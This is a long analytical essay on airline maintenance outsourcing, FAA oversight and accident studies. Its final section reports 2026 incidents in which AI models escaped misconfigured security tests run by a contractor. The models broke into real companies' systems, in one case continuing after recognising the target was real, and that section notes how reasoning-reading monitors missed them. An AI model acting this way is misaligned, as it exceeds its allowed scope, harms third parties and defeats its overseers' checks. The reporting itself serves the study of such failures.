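On 6 October 1998 he left a message at the FAA's Oakland office saying that Alaska was "pencil whipping" its task cards, meaning signing for work or inspections that nobody had done. He told FAA inspector Tom Tesseny that supervisors had signed for work that they had no authority to approve or that mechanics had not done, and gave specific examples. He later told CBS News that there was "a lot of pressure to get aircraft out on time" (*Airline Was Under Investigation*).

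Liotine wore a hidden microphone for federal agents and recorded several supervisors, according to The Seattle Times' *No criminal charges against Alaska; airline settles with whistle-blower* (2001). On 22 December 1998 the agents searched the company and seized records. A federal grand jury in San Francisco examined the allegations, and prosecutors subpoenaed the maintenance records of 11 aircraft serviced at Oakland. After the crash, the prosecutors extended the inquiry to Flight 261.

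Tesseny confirmed Liotine's allegations and in June 1999 proposed fining Alaska $8.7 million for flying two MD-80s more than 840 times without assurance that mechanics had properly completed their maintenance. His superiors reduced the fine to $44,000, or about $52 a flight. The Seattle Times did not report why. The FAA also revoked the mechanic's licences of two supervisors and suspended a third supervisor's for six months.

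Alaska put Liotine on paid leave in August 1999, saying he had become disruptive. After the crash, it said on its website that he had been "incorrect" to recommend replacing the jackscrew. It also suggested that he had gone to the authorities because two of the supervisors he accused had passed him over for promotion, and said he had not taken his concerns to the company first. Liotine said he had tried to warn company officials. He sued Alaska for defamation, seeking $20 million.

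In December 2001 Alaska settled Liotine's suit and dropped its appeal against the $44,000 penalty, admitting nothing in either case. The settlement was for about $500,000, according to a person familiar with the confidential terms, and Liotine agreed to leave the company. On 19 December the US Attorney's office in San Francisco announced that, on the evidence collected, it would not be appropriate to charge Alaska "at this time". It gave no reasons and said that it would keep following the NTSB's investigation. The NTSB reported a year later. HistoryLink lists a *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* article of 12 August 2003 headed "No Criminal Charges Filed in Alaska Airlines Crash".

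The FAA's penalties support Liotine's account of the two MD-80s, but they do not show that anyone falsified records for Flight 261. The closest connection is the jackscrew lubrication recorded at Oakland in January 1999, a few weeks after the search. That lubrication was probably one of those that failed, but investigators could not tell whether it was done badly or signed for and never done.

The NTSB found excessive jackscrew wear rates on two of Alaska's other MD-80s and could explain them only by a lack of lubrication. It blamed the lack of lubrication on either poor training or poor supervision.

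### Twelve people in Seattle

The FAA office responsible for Alaska was authorised to have 15 staff but had 12 at the time of the Flight 261 crash. They were a supervisor, three principal inspectors, five operations inspectors and three inspectors who helped from other regions.

Some of the office's inspectors had already clashed with their managers over Alaska. Mary Rose Diefenderfer became principal operations inspector in 1993, when two former FAA inspectors held senior jobs at the airline. She said that when Alaska was unhappy with her team for raising safety issues, "FAA management was not happy". In 1997 two of her assistants documented that about 30 pilots were flying as captains without having passed a final check flight. Alaska's chief pilot acknowledged that the airline was not doing these checks, but the FAA dropped the case. The agency removed Diefenderfer from her post that June,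 and her assistants left within four months.

Their complaints were about pilot training and flight operations, so they are only indirect evidence about maintenance oversight. The FAA told The Seattle Times that it had overseen Alaska according to regulation and best practice.

In October 1998 the FAA moved Alaska and the nine other largest airlines to a new inspection method, the Air Transportation Oversight System (ATOS). The old method relied heavily on separate spot checks, such as the ramp inspections that had dominated the FAA's work at ValuJet. Under ATOS, inspectors divided an airline into seven systems and 88 smaller elements and looked for weaknesses in how each was designed and run. GAO reported in 1999 that ATOS was "largely responsive" to past concerns about the FAA's inspections.

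But ATOS also took a lot of time. The Seattle office's plan for Alaska called for 226 airworthiness inspections and 153 operations inspections. Inspectors needed training in the new method, and those not assigned to Alaska could no longer inspect it. The principal maintenance inspector, who retired in November 1999 after eight and a half years in the job, said that the number of other offices providing support had fallen from about nine to three. He called it "a terrible transition" and testified that "nobody was out there looking at the carrier". His supervisor agreed that surveillance had probably decreased.

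The ATOS programme manager still thought the new system produced much better data. He conceded the FAA should have kept some of the old inspections running during the change, but said "we shut off the old one and started the new one". As a result, the FAA was watching Alaska less closely while it learned to use inspections it had redesigned partly in response to ValuJet.

On 12 November 1999, 80 days before the crash, the supervisor warned the FAA's director of flight standards that staffing had "reached a critical point". He asked for at least four more airworthiness inspectors and one for cabin safety. Without them, he wrote, "the risk of incidents or accidents at Alaska Airlines is heightened".

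The memorandum was a clear warning, but it did not identify any fault in Alaska's maintenance. Much of it concerned Alaska's complaints that the office was too slow to deal with the airline's requests, and it included an admission that the office had rushed some approvals at the "eleventh hour". Inspectors hired in response could hardly have been trained before the end of January. By September 2002 the office had 35 people.

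### The inspection of April 2000

A team of 15 led from FAA headquarters inspected Alaska's Seattle and Oakland bases from 3 to 19 April 2000. It made 15 findings about the maintenance programme, more than in any other area. Among its main criticisms were the following:

- The maintenance manual did not describe how mechanics actually did the work.
- Two aircraft had returned to service from C checks with incomplete paperwork, which made the team doubt whether mechanics had finished all the work.
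- Mechanics altered or deleted steps on the work cards for heavy checks without approval from engineering or quality control.
- Shifts used handover forms inconsistently and left some of them incomplete.
- On-the-job training had no set content and no standard for passing.
- Staff postponed repairs without using the approved lists, sometimes leaving faults for long periods.

Alaska was supposed to catch such problems through its own monitoring programme. But its quality assurance department seemed understaffed, and its audits were late and incomplete. The department had modelled its checklists on those of the Coordinating Agency for Supplier Evaluation, whose generic list ValuJet had used to audit SabreTech.

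Nick Lacey, the FAA's director of flight standards, said that the inspectors had found no unsafe aircraft but had "serious concerns" about documents, record-keeping and quality assurance, as Ramon Lopez reported for FlightGlobal. Alaska maintained that most of its mistakes were paperwork errors. Such errors can still matter for safety, because a missing signature may be the only sign that someone skipped a job.

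On 2 June the FAA proposed suspending Alaska's authority to do heavy maintenance. A suspension would have forced the airline to contract out major jobs to other airlines, according to CNN Money (2000). The inspectors already expected a staff shortage at Oakland to push more C checks to contractors, and they warned that the airline did not have enough quality staff at those contractors either.

### How Alaska kept its authority

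Alaska avoided the suspension by submitting an action plan, which the FAA accepted on 29 June. The airline promised to audit every document from every heavy check, standardise training and watch its contractors more closely. It created more than 130 posts in maintenance and engineering, and the post of vice-president of safety, who reported to the chief executive. Its own consultants had made more than 170 recommendations that month. Eaton (2000) reported in *Alaska Air* that the consultants found poor communication and marginal staffing, and said that Alaska must rebuild its safety culture.

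These problems were expensive for an airline that had made its money by using its aircraft intensively. Alaska shelved its expansion plans and made its first loss in seven years, according to The Seattle Times' *How the crash changed Alaska Airlines* (2001).

The FAA returned in September 2000 and found the new programmes so incomplete that it reduced its evaluation to a "progress check". It also found that the document governing Alaska's reliability programme, which the airline used to justify longer intervals, still had no method for setting limits on extensions. In July 2001 a 12-member FAA panel concluded that Alaska had met or exceeded all its commitments and had added 341 maintenance posts.

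The NTSB was not convinced. The panel had relied mainly on presentations by Alaska's managers and a brief visit to Seattle. Also, in March and April 2002, mechanics at Oakland and at a contractor near Seattle removed two sound jackscrews after doing the end-play check incorrectly, even though Alaska said everyone who did the check had received four hours of special training.

The Board's staff wanted another major FAA inspection, but its members rejected the idea. John Goglia objected that the FAA should not single out Alaska when two other airlines were in bankruptcy, and said Alaska was improving: "It's not changed. It's changing." Two other members supported him, according to The Seattle Times. The pilots' union and several victims' relatives were disappointed.

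Goglia later became more critical. In 2005, mechanics reported finding no visible grease on a jackscrew after an outside company had maintained the aircraft. Goglia called the report a "wake-up call" for Alaska to supervise its contractors more closely, according to AviationPros' *FAA Investigates Safety Complaint Against Alaska Airlines*. The airline could not establish the jackscrew's exact condition because the mechanics had already applied new grease.

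### Deficient oversight of a compliant aircraft

The NTSB found that Alaska's maintenance programme had "widespread systemic deficiencies" and that the FAA's surveillance had been deficient "for at least several years". It could not establish whether the vacant posts, incomplete forms or other general failings contributed to the crash.

ATOS explains only the last 15 months of poor surveillance, and FAA officials acknowledged only that surveillance had been inadequate for at least a year. The Board inferred that the problem had lasted longer, partly from the scale of the problems the FAA found in April 2000. An August 1995 inspection supports that inference. A nine-member FAA team reported potential problems with Alaska's maintenance training and described a mechanic who had tested the wrong system, and the training was still informal in 2000.

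The Board also found that Alaska had dispatched Flight 261 in accordance with FAA regulations and approved procedures. This counts in Alaska's favour but does not weaken the finding against the FAA, which had consented to the intervals Alaska was following. Neither the lubrication nor the end-play check was overdue, so an inspector who compared the aircraft's records with the approved programme that morning would have had no reason to stop the flight. Someone would have had to question the intervals themselves or examine the jackscrew to find the danger.

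## Whether financial pressure and outsourcing make airlines less safe

Flights 592 and 261 attract attention because they crashed, so they cannot show how often cost cutting leads to an accident. Many other airlines contracted out heavy checks or lengthened maintenance intervals in the 1990s without losing an aircraft. US Airways greased its jackscrews about as rarely as Alaska did and reported no problems with them. Estimating the risk requires comparing many airlines, including those that had no crashes.

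The two crashes are not evidence that contracted work is worse. Repair stations did nearly half of US airlines' maintenance in 1996, so even if contracted work were just as safe, roughly half of all maintenance-related crashes would follow it, as one of these two did.

### Profits and accidents

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 to see whether they had more accidents after less profitable years. She measured profit by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating expenses but before interest and tax. She used the previous year's margin because an accident itself costs money and could lower the margin in the year it happens.

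An accident meant any event involving a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. The average airline had 1.35 a year but a fatal one only about once in six years, so she concentrated on the total. Her model gave each departure a small chance of an accident:

expected accidents = departures × exp(*a* + *b* × last year's margin + other factors)

The other factors included average flight length, the airline's accumulated experience and its share of foreign flights. A separate term for each year accounted for changes that affected every airline, such as better technology. If *b* is negative, higher profits go with fewer accidents.

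She estimated *b* at −0.97, with a standard error of 0.54. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, one standard deviation in her data, was associated with a 7.4 per cent lower accident rate. At 1981–86 rates, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. With that difference, an airline making 228 flights a day, as ValuJet did in September 1995, would have one fewer accident about every 48 years.

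The estimate is less than two standard errors from zero, so it is weak evidence by itself. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own average over the period. That comparison removes lasting differences between airlines, including the possibility that some have managers who are good at both making money and keeping aircraft safe. She also estimated the effect by size of airline. Her coefficients imply the following when an airline's margin falls by 7.6 points:

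| Size | Departures a year | Airlines | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Under 75,000 | 15 | 23% higher |
| Medium | 75,000–225,000 | 14 | 15% higher |
| Large | Over 225,000 | 6 | 5% higher, but could be chance |

Accident rates in her sample were falling by about 7 per cent a year for reasons unrelated to any one airline's profits, so a bad year set a small airline back by about three years of that progress.

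The accident data were too thin to show that the three groups really differed, so Rose looked at incidents, lesser hazards reported by airlines or the FAA, at 26 airlines in 1981–86. When margins were one percentage point higher, small airlines had 4 to 8 per cent fewer incidents, medium ones had 2 to 3 per cent fewer, and large ones had slightly more. These differences between the groups were too big to be chance, but what counts as an incident is partly a judgement, and a careful airline may report more of them. Rose argued that if struggling airlines reported fewer incidents, the effect she found would look smaller than it was.

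On this evidence, profit and safety are linked only at small and medium airlines. "Small" is relative, since she left out commuter airlines. At its September 1995 rate, ValuJet would have just qualified as medium. She suggested that the largest airlines might find it easier to raise money, or that the FAA might watch them more closely.

Earlier studies had found little connection, but they used data covering only short periods before deregulation. William Evans, whose 1989 manuscript Rose cites, studied 105 airlines and got nearly the same estimate with less precision. Neither result shows that poorer airlines skimped on maintenance. Rose had no usable data on what airlines spent on safety, and the accidents she studied include those caused by pilots' mistakes.

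ValuJet and Alaska fit Rose's pattern badly. ValuJet's operating profit was almost 26 per cent of revenue in 1994, and Alaska's annual profit had risen nearly eightfold in the four years before its crash. Alaska had lengthened its lubrication interval in 1994, soon after two years of losses, but a study using a one-year lag would miss a decision whose effects took five years to appear. Rose tried longer lags but could not separate their effects with her data.

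A later study by Madsen covered 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, a period that includes both crashes. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* reported that airlines were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 per cent deviation from an airline's profit goal was associated with a 7 per cent lower likelihood of an accident.

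Both studies imply that an unusually profitable airline is safer. For an airline doing unusually badly, Rose's results imply more accidents and Madsen's imply fewer. Their methods may explain part of this difference, because Rose's equation allows the accident rate only to rise or fall steadily with profit and so could not have detected a peak in the middle. A peak near the profit target would make sense if managers slightly short of it put off spending to reach it, while those far from it have nothing to gain by doing so. Madsen, however, did not think that managers consciously cut safety spending to hit a target. His result fits ValuJet and Alaska better because it allows a financially healthy airline to be at risk, but like Rose's, it does not identify maintenance as the cause.

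### Longer intervals that did no visible harm

In *Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?*, Kennet (1993) used engine histories from the manufacturer Pratt & Whitney. He found that engines ran significantly longer between major overhauls after deregulation, even when he controlled for other influences on the overhaul cycle. He found no resulting increase in how often engines shut down in flight.

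Kennet concluded that airlines had responded to competition by choosing better overhaul times. He suggested that they may also have paid less attention to minor problems between scheduled maintenance visits and done better work during those visits.

His follow-up study, *A structural model of aircraft engine maintenance (replication data)* (Kennet, 1994), modelled an airline as weighing the cost of overhauling an engine now against the expected cost of continuing to run it, including the risk of failure. He tested the model on 42 engine histories. It did not explain airlines' decisions before deregulation but fitted their decisions afterwards. Airlines evidently based overhauls more on cost once they had to compete on price, and by his measure this did not harm the engines.

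This is the best evidence here that an airline can save money on maintenance without making the maintenance worse. It applies most readily to parts that give some warning. Instruments show when an engine is running badly, shutdowns are recorded, and an airliner can normally land with one engine out. The airline learns from the failure and can shorten the maintenance interval. Alaska's jackscrew gave no such warning, so the airline did not know the risk it was supposed to weigh.

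Studies of deregulation as a whole also found little harm. Rose's data show no rise in accident risk after 1978. Shughart, an economist writing in a journal of the Cato Institute, a free-market think-tank, had expected deregulation to increase deaths but found no evidence that it had done so on domestic flights from 1972 to 1986. De Jager (1993), in *The Effects of Airline Deregulation on Airline Safety*, found a statistically significant effect but considered it too small to justify bringing regulation back. These studies end too early to cover either crash or most of the growth in contract maintenance.

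### Air Midwest Flight 5481

On 8 January 2003, Air Midwest Flight 5481, a 19-seat Beech 1900D flying as US Airways Express, crashed just after taking off from Charlotte, North Carolina, killing all 21 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Pitch Control During Takeoff Air Midwest Flight 5481*, somebody had incorrectly adjusted the elevator controls, and the aircraft was loaded with its weight too far back.

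Mechanics had worked on the aircraft two nights earlier at Huntington, West Virginia. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Pitch Control During Takeoff* (2004), the pilots could move the elevator 14.7 degrees in the nose-down direction before the check, but only about 7 degrees afterwards. The aircraft still flew normally at first, and even its most tail-heavy flight before the accident needed no more than 6.5 degrees. Flight 5481 needed about 9.5 degrees to recover when its nose pitched up.

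Air Midwest contracted out all its maintenance. At Huntington it hired Raytheon Aerospace, which supplied a site manager and two inspectors, one of whom served as foreman. Raytheon Aerospace got its seven mechanics from a third company, Structural Modification and Repair Technicians (SMART). SMART checked the mechanics' backgrounds and interviewed them by telephone before recruiting them, but did not supervise their work. The mechanics stayed about three months on average. The five on duty that night had been there two to seven weeks, and none had completed the training for the check they were doing.

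Air Midwest had its own manager at Huntington, but he worked days and the mechanics worked nights. He told investigators he had "no authority over anybody" and had to take any problem to Raytheon Aerospace's site manager, who also worked days. ValuJet's representatives had been similarly restricted in SabreTech's hangar, though they could watch the work.

The airline had noticed that the station was short of supervisors. In November 2002 its auditor found one foreman and one inspector where there should have been two of each, and gave the station 30 days to respond. Six weeks later, five days before the crash, Raytheon Aerospace's manager replied that he had increased the maintenance staff by 20 per cent. He had hired two mechanics but no foreman or inspector. The main inspector was off on the night of the check, so the foreman took over his duties. The foreman was also giving on-the-job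 training, which the absent inspector later said the foreman should not have been doing.

The FAA watched Air Midwest more closely than it had watched ValuJet's contractors. The principal maintenance inspector oversaw no other airline and had two assistants. He said he tried to visit each maintenance station two or three times a year and to return at night to see the work. He went to Huntington in September 2002 and, according to Raytheon Aerospace's manager, said the mechanics seemed very competent. He did not speak to the mechanics, and he did not know before the crash that a third company employed them.

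The NTSB's *Loss of Pitch Control Caused Fatal Airliner Crash in Charlotte, North Carolina* (2004) lists the lack of oversight at Huntington by both Air Midwest and the FAA as contributing to the accident. Maintenance staff said nobody pressured them to return aircraft to service, and they normally had only one aircraft a night. The crash is therefore better evidence about layers of contractors than about haste. Air Midwest's inexpensive remedy was to move its site managers to the night shift.

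### What the auditors found

The DOT Inspector General has audited contract maintenance repeatedly since the two crashes. The 2008 audit found that nine large airlines outsourced 71 per cent of their heavy airframe checks in 2007, up from 34 per cent in 2003. These percentages are based on the number of checks, so they are higher than those in the office's earlier series, which were based on spending.

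Inspector General Calvin Scovel told a House subcommittee that the FAA did not always know who was maintaining airliners or what they were doing, according to AVweb's *More FAA Oversight Of Repair Facilities Needed*. Airlines had begun reporting their use of contractors, but they left out some that did critical component repairs, and the FAA did not check the reports.

Some of these shops held no FAA certificate. An airline may use such a shop if a suitably licensed person approves the work under the airline's authority. The shop does not need the quality control system that Part 145 requires, and the FAA does not routinely inspect it as a repair station. The Inspector General's office cited the example of Air Midwest's Huntington station, where the inspector and mechanics worked under an airline's certificate, without a repair station certificate.

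More than 400 repair stations in Europe held FAA certificates, and a 2011 agreement let European authorities inspect them on the FAA's behalf. DOT OIG's *FAA Has Not Effectively Implemented Repair Station Oversight in the European Union* criticised the agency for meeting the deadline to hand over these inspections without first making sure that the European authorities were ready. The repair stations' trade association, ARSA, called the auditors' reasoning "old and familiar" but acknowledged that inspectors' training was a known problem.

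Audits like these show where a bad repair could go unnoticed, but not how many bad repairs there are or whether an airline's own mechanics would have done better.

### The rules since 2015

In March 2015 the FAA issued a rule, section 121.368, that went further than the reforms it made after ValuJet. An airline must give the FAA a list of all its maintenance contractors, with their addresses and the type of work they do, and update it monthly when anything changes. The airline must also be "directly in charge" of contracted work that is essential to safety, is scheduled maintenance or is a required inspection, and it must supervise and control that work.

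ValuJet's agreement with SabreTech barred ValuJet's representatives from supervising SabreTech's employees, which would be hard to reconcile with that rule. But the rule only requires the airline's representative to be available for consultation, so a manager could be asleep during the work as long as the mechanics could wake him.

Congress added requirements for foreign repair stations in section 302 of the *FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024*. The Act calls for more unannounced inspections, more reporting of heavy maintenance abroad and new qualifications for maintenance workers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 Federal Aviation Administration Reauthorization*. The Transport Workers Union, which represents US mechanics and so has an interest in keeping maintenance work in the United States, says the Act also requires foreign supervisors to hold a mechanic's or repairman's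 certificate. The FAA missed the 16 November 2025 deadline for that requirement, according to the union's *FAA must act to implement critical safety standards*.

ARSA's *Helping FAA Quickly Meet New Foreign Oversight Requirements* reported that industry groups had already told the FAA it could meet the Act's inspection and other oversight mandates through existing rules. The reporting requirement is further along. ARSA's *Maintaining Simplicity in Newly Required Part 121 Reports* describes an August 2026 FAA notice listing what airlines must submit each year: where each foreign shop did heavy maintenance, what work it did, when it finished, and which defects affecting safe operation the airline identified.

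The newest audits are about the FAA's supervision of airlines. In July 2025 the Inspector General's office reported that the FAA had left problems with "remote return to service" at SkyWest, a regional airline, unresolved for more than four years (DOT OIG, 2025). In this practice, the person who approves an aircraft for flight is not with it. The FAA office was trying to settle 32 such issues, according to Aviation News Online's *FAA has not resolved ongoing issues in SkyWest maintenance* (2025). Its managers had also told inspectors to deal with violations by a method not in the agency's guidance, and inspectors did not always recognise repeat violations.

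The Inspector General's report of 18 February 2026 on the FAA's oversight of United Airlines found the agency's travel budget, staffing and workforce planning "insufficient to oversee safety risks", according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026). A third of positions were vacant, AVweb's *Audit Finds FAA Oversight Gaps At United* reported, and some inspectors did not know they could ask the airline for safety data. Inspectors sometimes did inspections "virtually" when the FAA lacked staff or money for travel, according to Fortune (2026). United said it worked closely with the FAA every day and had long supported giving the agency the resources it needs.

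Rose suggested that closer FAA attention might protect the largest airlines from the effects of a bad year. The United audit is relevant because United was one of the six large airlines in her sample. That protection looks less dependable if a third of the posts are empty.

Gilbert (2026), in *Latest DOT IG Audit Underway of FAA Repair Station Oversight*, reported in March that the Inspector General was examining whether FAA offices apply the same standards when they certify domestic repair stations. The audit was the third in a series required by the 2024 Act, and the Inspector General had not yet published the first two.

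### Whether a specialist does better work

A specialist shop can do better work than an airline's own hangar if it has experience with the job. Neither airline got that experience when it contracted out the work. SabreTech had never replaced this kind of oxygen generator at Miami, and the mechanics at Huntington were learning the job as they did it.

Experience also depends on mechanics staying in their jobs. Both managers at Huntington thought SMART's mechanics were as capable as Raytheon Aerospace's own employees, but Raytheon Aerospace's manager thought its employees might be more committed. Using in-house mechanics doesn't guarantee good maintenance, since Alaska's own mechanics were responsible for greasing the jackscrew.

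Comparing contracted and in-house work fairly is difficult because airlines do not choose at random which jobs to send out. They tend to contract out heavy checks, which uncover and sometimes cause more defects than light ones, and small airlines contract out more than large ones. A simple count of defects could make repair stations look worse than they are, or better if airlines keep their most difficult aircraft in-house. A fairer test would follow the same airline as its share of contracted work changes, as Rose did with profits, and compare defects after the same type of check. The new reports on foreign maintenance will supply part of the data, but the Act does not require matching reports for work done in the United States.

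### Fewer deaths since 2001

Deaths on US airlines have fallen steeply while airlines have contracted out more maintenance. American Airlines Flight 587 killed 265 people in New York in November 2001, and Colgan Air Flight 3407 killed 50 near Buffalo in February 2009. For almost 16 years after the Colgan crash, no passenger flight under Part 121 had an accident that killed more than one person. According to GAO, contractors did well over half of the maintenance early in that period.

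The record shows that contracting out on this scale need not lead to frequent fatal crashes. It may still have had a smaller effect, which improvements in pilot training, warnings of high ground and the sharing of safety data between airlines could have hidden. To use invented figures, if maintenance caused one fatal accident in ten and contracting it out increased those accidents by half, the total would rise by only 5 per cent, too little to notice during a long decline in accidents.

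There are also too few maintenance crashes to compare. Apart from Air Midwest, the clearest case is Chalk's Ocean Airways Flight 101, a seaplane that lost a wing off Miami in December 2005, killing 20 people. The NTSB blamed the airline's maintenance programme for failing to find and properly repair fatigue cracks. The long run without a major accident ended in January 2025, when a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington and 67 people died. Neither the sharp rise in deaths from that collision nor the absence of major accidents before it is a measure of maintenance quality.

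## The testing contractor behind several AI developers' security incidents in 2026

AI developers also pay outside firms to do some of their safety work. One such firm is the Israeli security company Irregular. In 2026 a fault in its test networks let AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google break into real organisations' computer systems. The tests should have confined the models to made-up companies on a closed network.

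### What Irregular did for the developers

Before releasing a model, developers want to know how well it can hack so they can decide which safeguards to add. A common test is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model is given a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Testers switch off some of the safeguards that would stop a released model from hacking, to measure what it can do without them. That leaves the test's closed network as the main protection for outsiders.

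Irregular is an evaluation contractor, an outside firm that developers pay to test their models or run the test environment. It built simulated company networks and ran models in them. Irregular wrote in its August 2026 post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, that testing before a release takes at least thousands of simulations, on the new model and at least one other for comparison. The firm usually has 48 to 72 hours for this.

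At least four leading AI developers relied on Irregular, which, like SabreTech, worked for several customers at once. It had raised $80 million in a funding round led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Neither Bloomberg nor Irregular gives the size of the firm's staff.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives two reasons for using outside partners: they offer more varied tests than the company could build alone, and they assess its models independently. The paper does not list cost as a reason.

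### An open connection and a shared name

The models in Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributed this to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and wrote that neither company knew about the connection until late July. OpenAI (2026) called it a misconfiguration of the testing environment.

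Irregular made another mistake in an exercise that tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Its engineers invented a name for the company. Irregular normally checks that such names are not in use, but this time it missed a little-known website with the same name. The instructions gave the model the addresses of the simulated target, and the model kept to them in the vast majority of runs, but in a handful it targeted the real website.

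Anthropic first reported three incidents, each with a different version of its model Claude:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** broke into the real company with the shared name in four separate runs. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model's written reasoning eventually recognised that the company was real, but the model carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a harmful software package in a public library from which programmers install code. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from it to get further into that company's systems.
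- **An internal research model** could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the system was real.

An OpenAI model also broke into a real website that shared the fictional target's name, then found and used login details for running the site. Irregular found no effects beyond the site's own data. CNN's Gold reported that Meta's Muse Spark model exploited a weakness in another company's systems. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. One company had the same name as the fictional target, and Gemini got into the other two with login details it had found in public repositories.

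The open connection was the more serious of Irregular's two mistakes. The shared name would have done no harm on a closed network, and the harmful package and the scan of 9,000 targets did not depend on the name.

### How Anthropic found the fault

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from one of the company's own tests and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to start searching its records for similar incidents two days later. The same day, it found signs that Claude had reached the internet, and it stopped all its hacking tests. By 24 July it had identified the three incidents, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations.

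Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and the three incidents occurred in six of them. By 30 July it had contacted two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic also wrote in its post that "the affected organizations had not detected the activity", but it could not have known this about the third. The activity had not gone entirely unnoticed, because the code library's security systems had automatically removed the harmful package.

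Anthropic's first search missed a batch of tests with internet access, which its staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. This brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic wrote in September that the same partner had built all four tests, and SecurityWeek identified the partner as Irregular.

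Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity, but Anthropic was still using its own model to look for that model's misconduct. METR agreed to investigate independently, for eight weeks at first, with access to transcripts and staff. It was still investigating in October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

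### Who was meant to check the network

Irregular was responsible for setting up the network. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a Bloomberg event in London that the isolation guards "were not set up as they were intended" for these tests. The reports by Irregular, Anthropic and OpenAI do not identify who was supposed to check the guards.

Anthropic wrote in July that both sides could have taken measures to prevent the incidents, including testing every route to the internet beforehand. It said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a promise about future work and leaves open who had been responsible before. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment itself, and had needed a process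 for verifying that the environment was sealed. In these tests, Anthropic relied on Irregular to configure the environment correctly.

The companies' later plans also suggest that they had divided duties loosely. Irregular promised a clearer process for agreeing on each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and sets expectations for isolation and monitoring. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the network before every evaluation. The contracts may have clearly assigned this check to someone, but nobody did it well enough to find the open connection.

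Monitoring was also thin. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they happened, but for the rest it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had spent the spring strengthening its security, but wrote that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A random 10 per cent sample of the transcripts would have had a 47 per cent chance of including at least one of the six, and a 1 per cent sample would have had a 6 per cent chance. Anthropic did not say how large its samples were. The open connection should have been much easier to find, because it was there whether or not the model used it.

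Irregular gave a similar explanation for failing to notice the incidents. It said they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that standard security tools are little help because they flag most of what a model is supposed to do in a hacking test. But Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that telling the incidents apart from expected activity was "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing".

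Anthropic tested new automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run and look for recklessness or sabotage. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation and they accepted that description. A monitor that only watched for connections to outside addresses would not have had to judge the model's reasoning.

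Bloomberg reported that Lahav blamed time pressure as well as human error, although the direct quotations mention only the error. Time pressure is a plausible explanation because each of Anthropic's seven runs involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. On a 48-hour deadline, the longest would leave about 14 hours for setting up the test and reviewing the results. But a tight deadline does not explain why nobody found the open connection until July, when the earliest known intrusion had been in January.

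### Seven weeks of announcements

Irregular learned of the intrusions from one customer and then told the others. The public heard from each developer separately:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its first three incidents |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its incident |
| 5 August | Meta confirms its incident |
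| Later in August | Irregular publishes its post-mortem |
| September | Anthropic reports the fourth incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms three intrusions |

CTV News reported that Meta publicly named Irregular as the source of the misconfiguration. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would issue a full retrospective after investigating.

Google confirmed its intrusions only after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. By then it was one of the few AI developers that had not disclosed a security lapse, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). Irregular said it had told the relevant developers in late July. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google had informed the three companies and the authorities, but said it did not need to tell the public because its safety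 checks had worked as intended. Google was referring to Gemini stopping by itself in all three cases. However, Gemini stopped only after it had got into a real company's systems, and the check that should have kept it off the internet had failed.

On 7 August a reporter asked Irregular whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only customers affected. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, wrote that a spokesperson declined to answer because the investigation was continuing. If Irregular had told all the affected developers in late July, it already knew that Google was also affected. It may have owed its customers confidentiality, since contractors are rarely free to disclose a customer's accident.

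That does not explain this line in the August post-mortem: "We have timed this report to follow public comments from all relevant customers". Google commented publicly weeks later, and further down, the post refers only to "some of the relevant parties" completing their disclosures.

### One issue or several incidents

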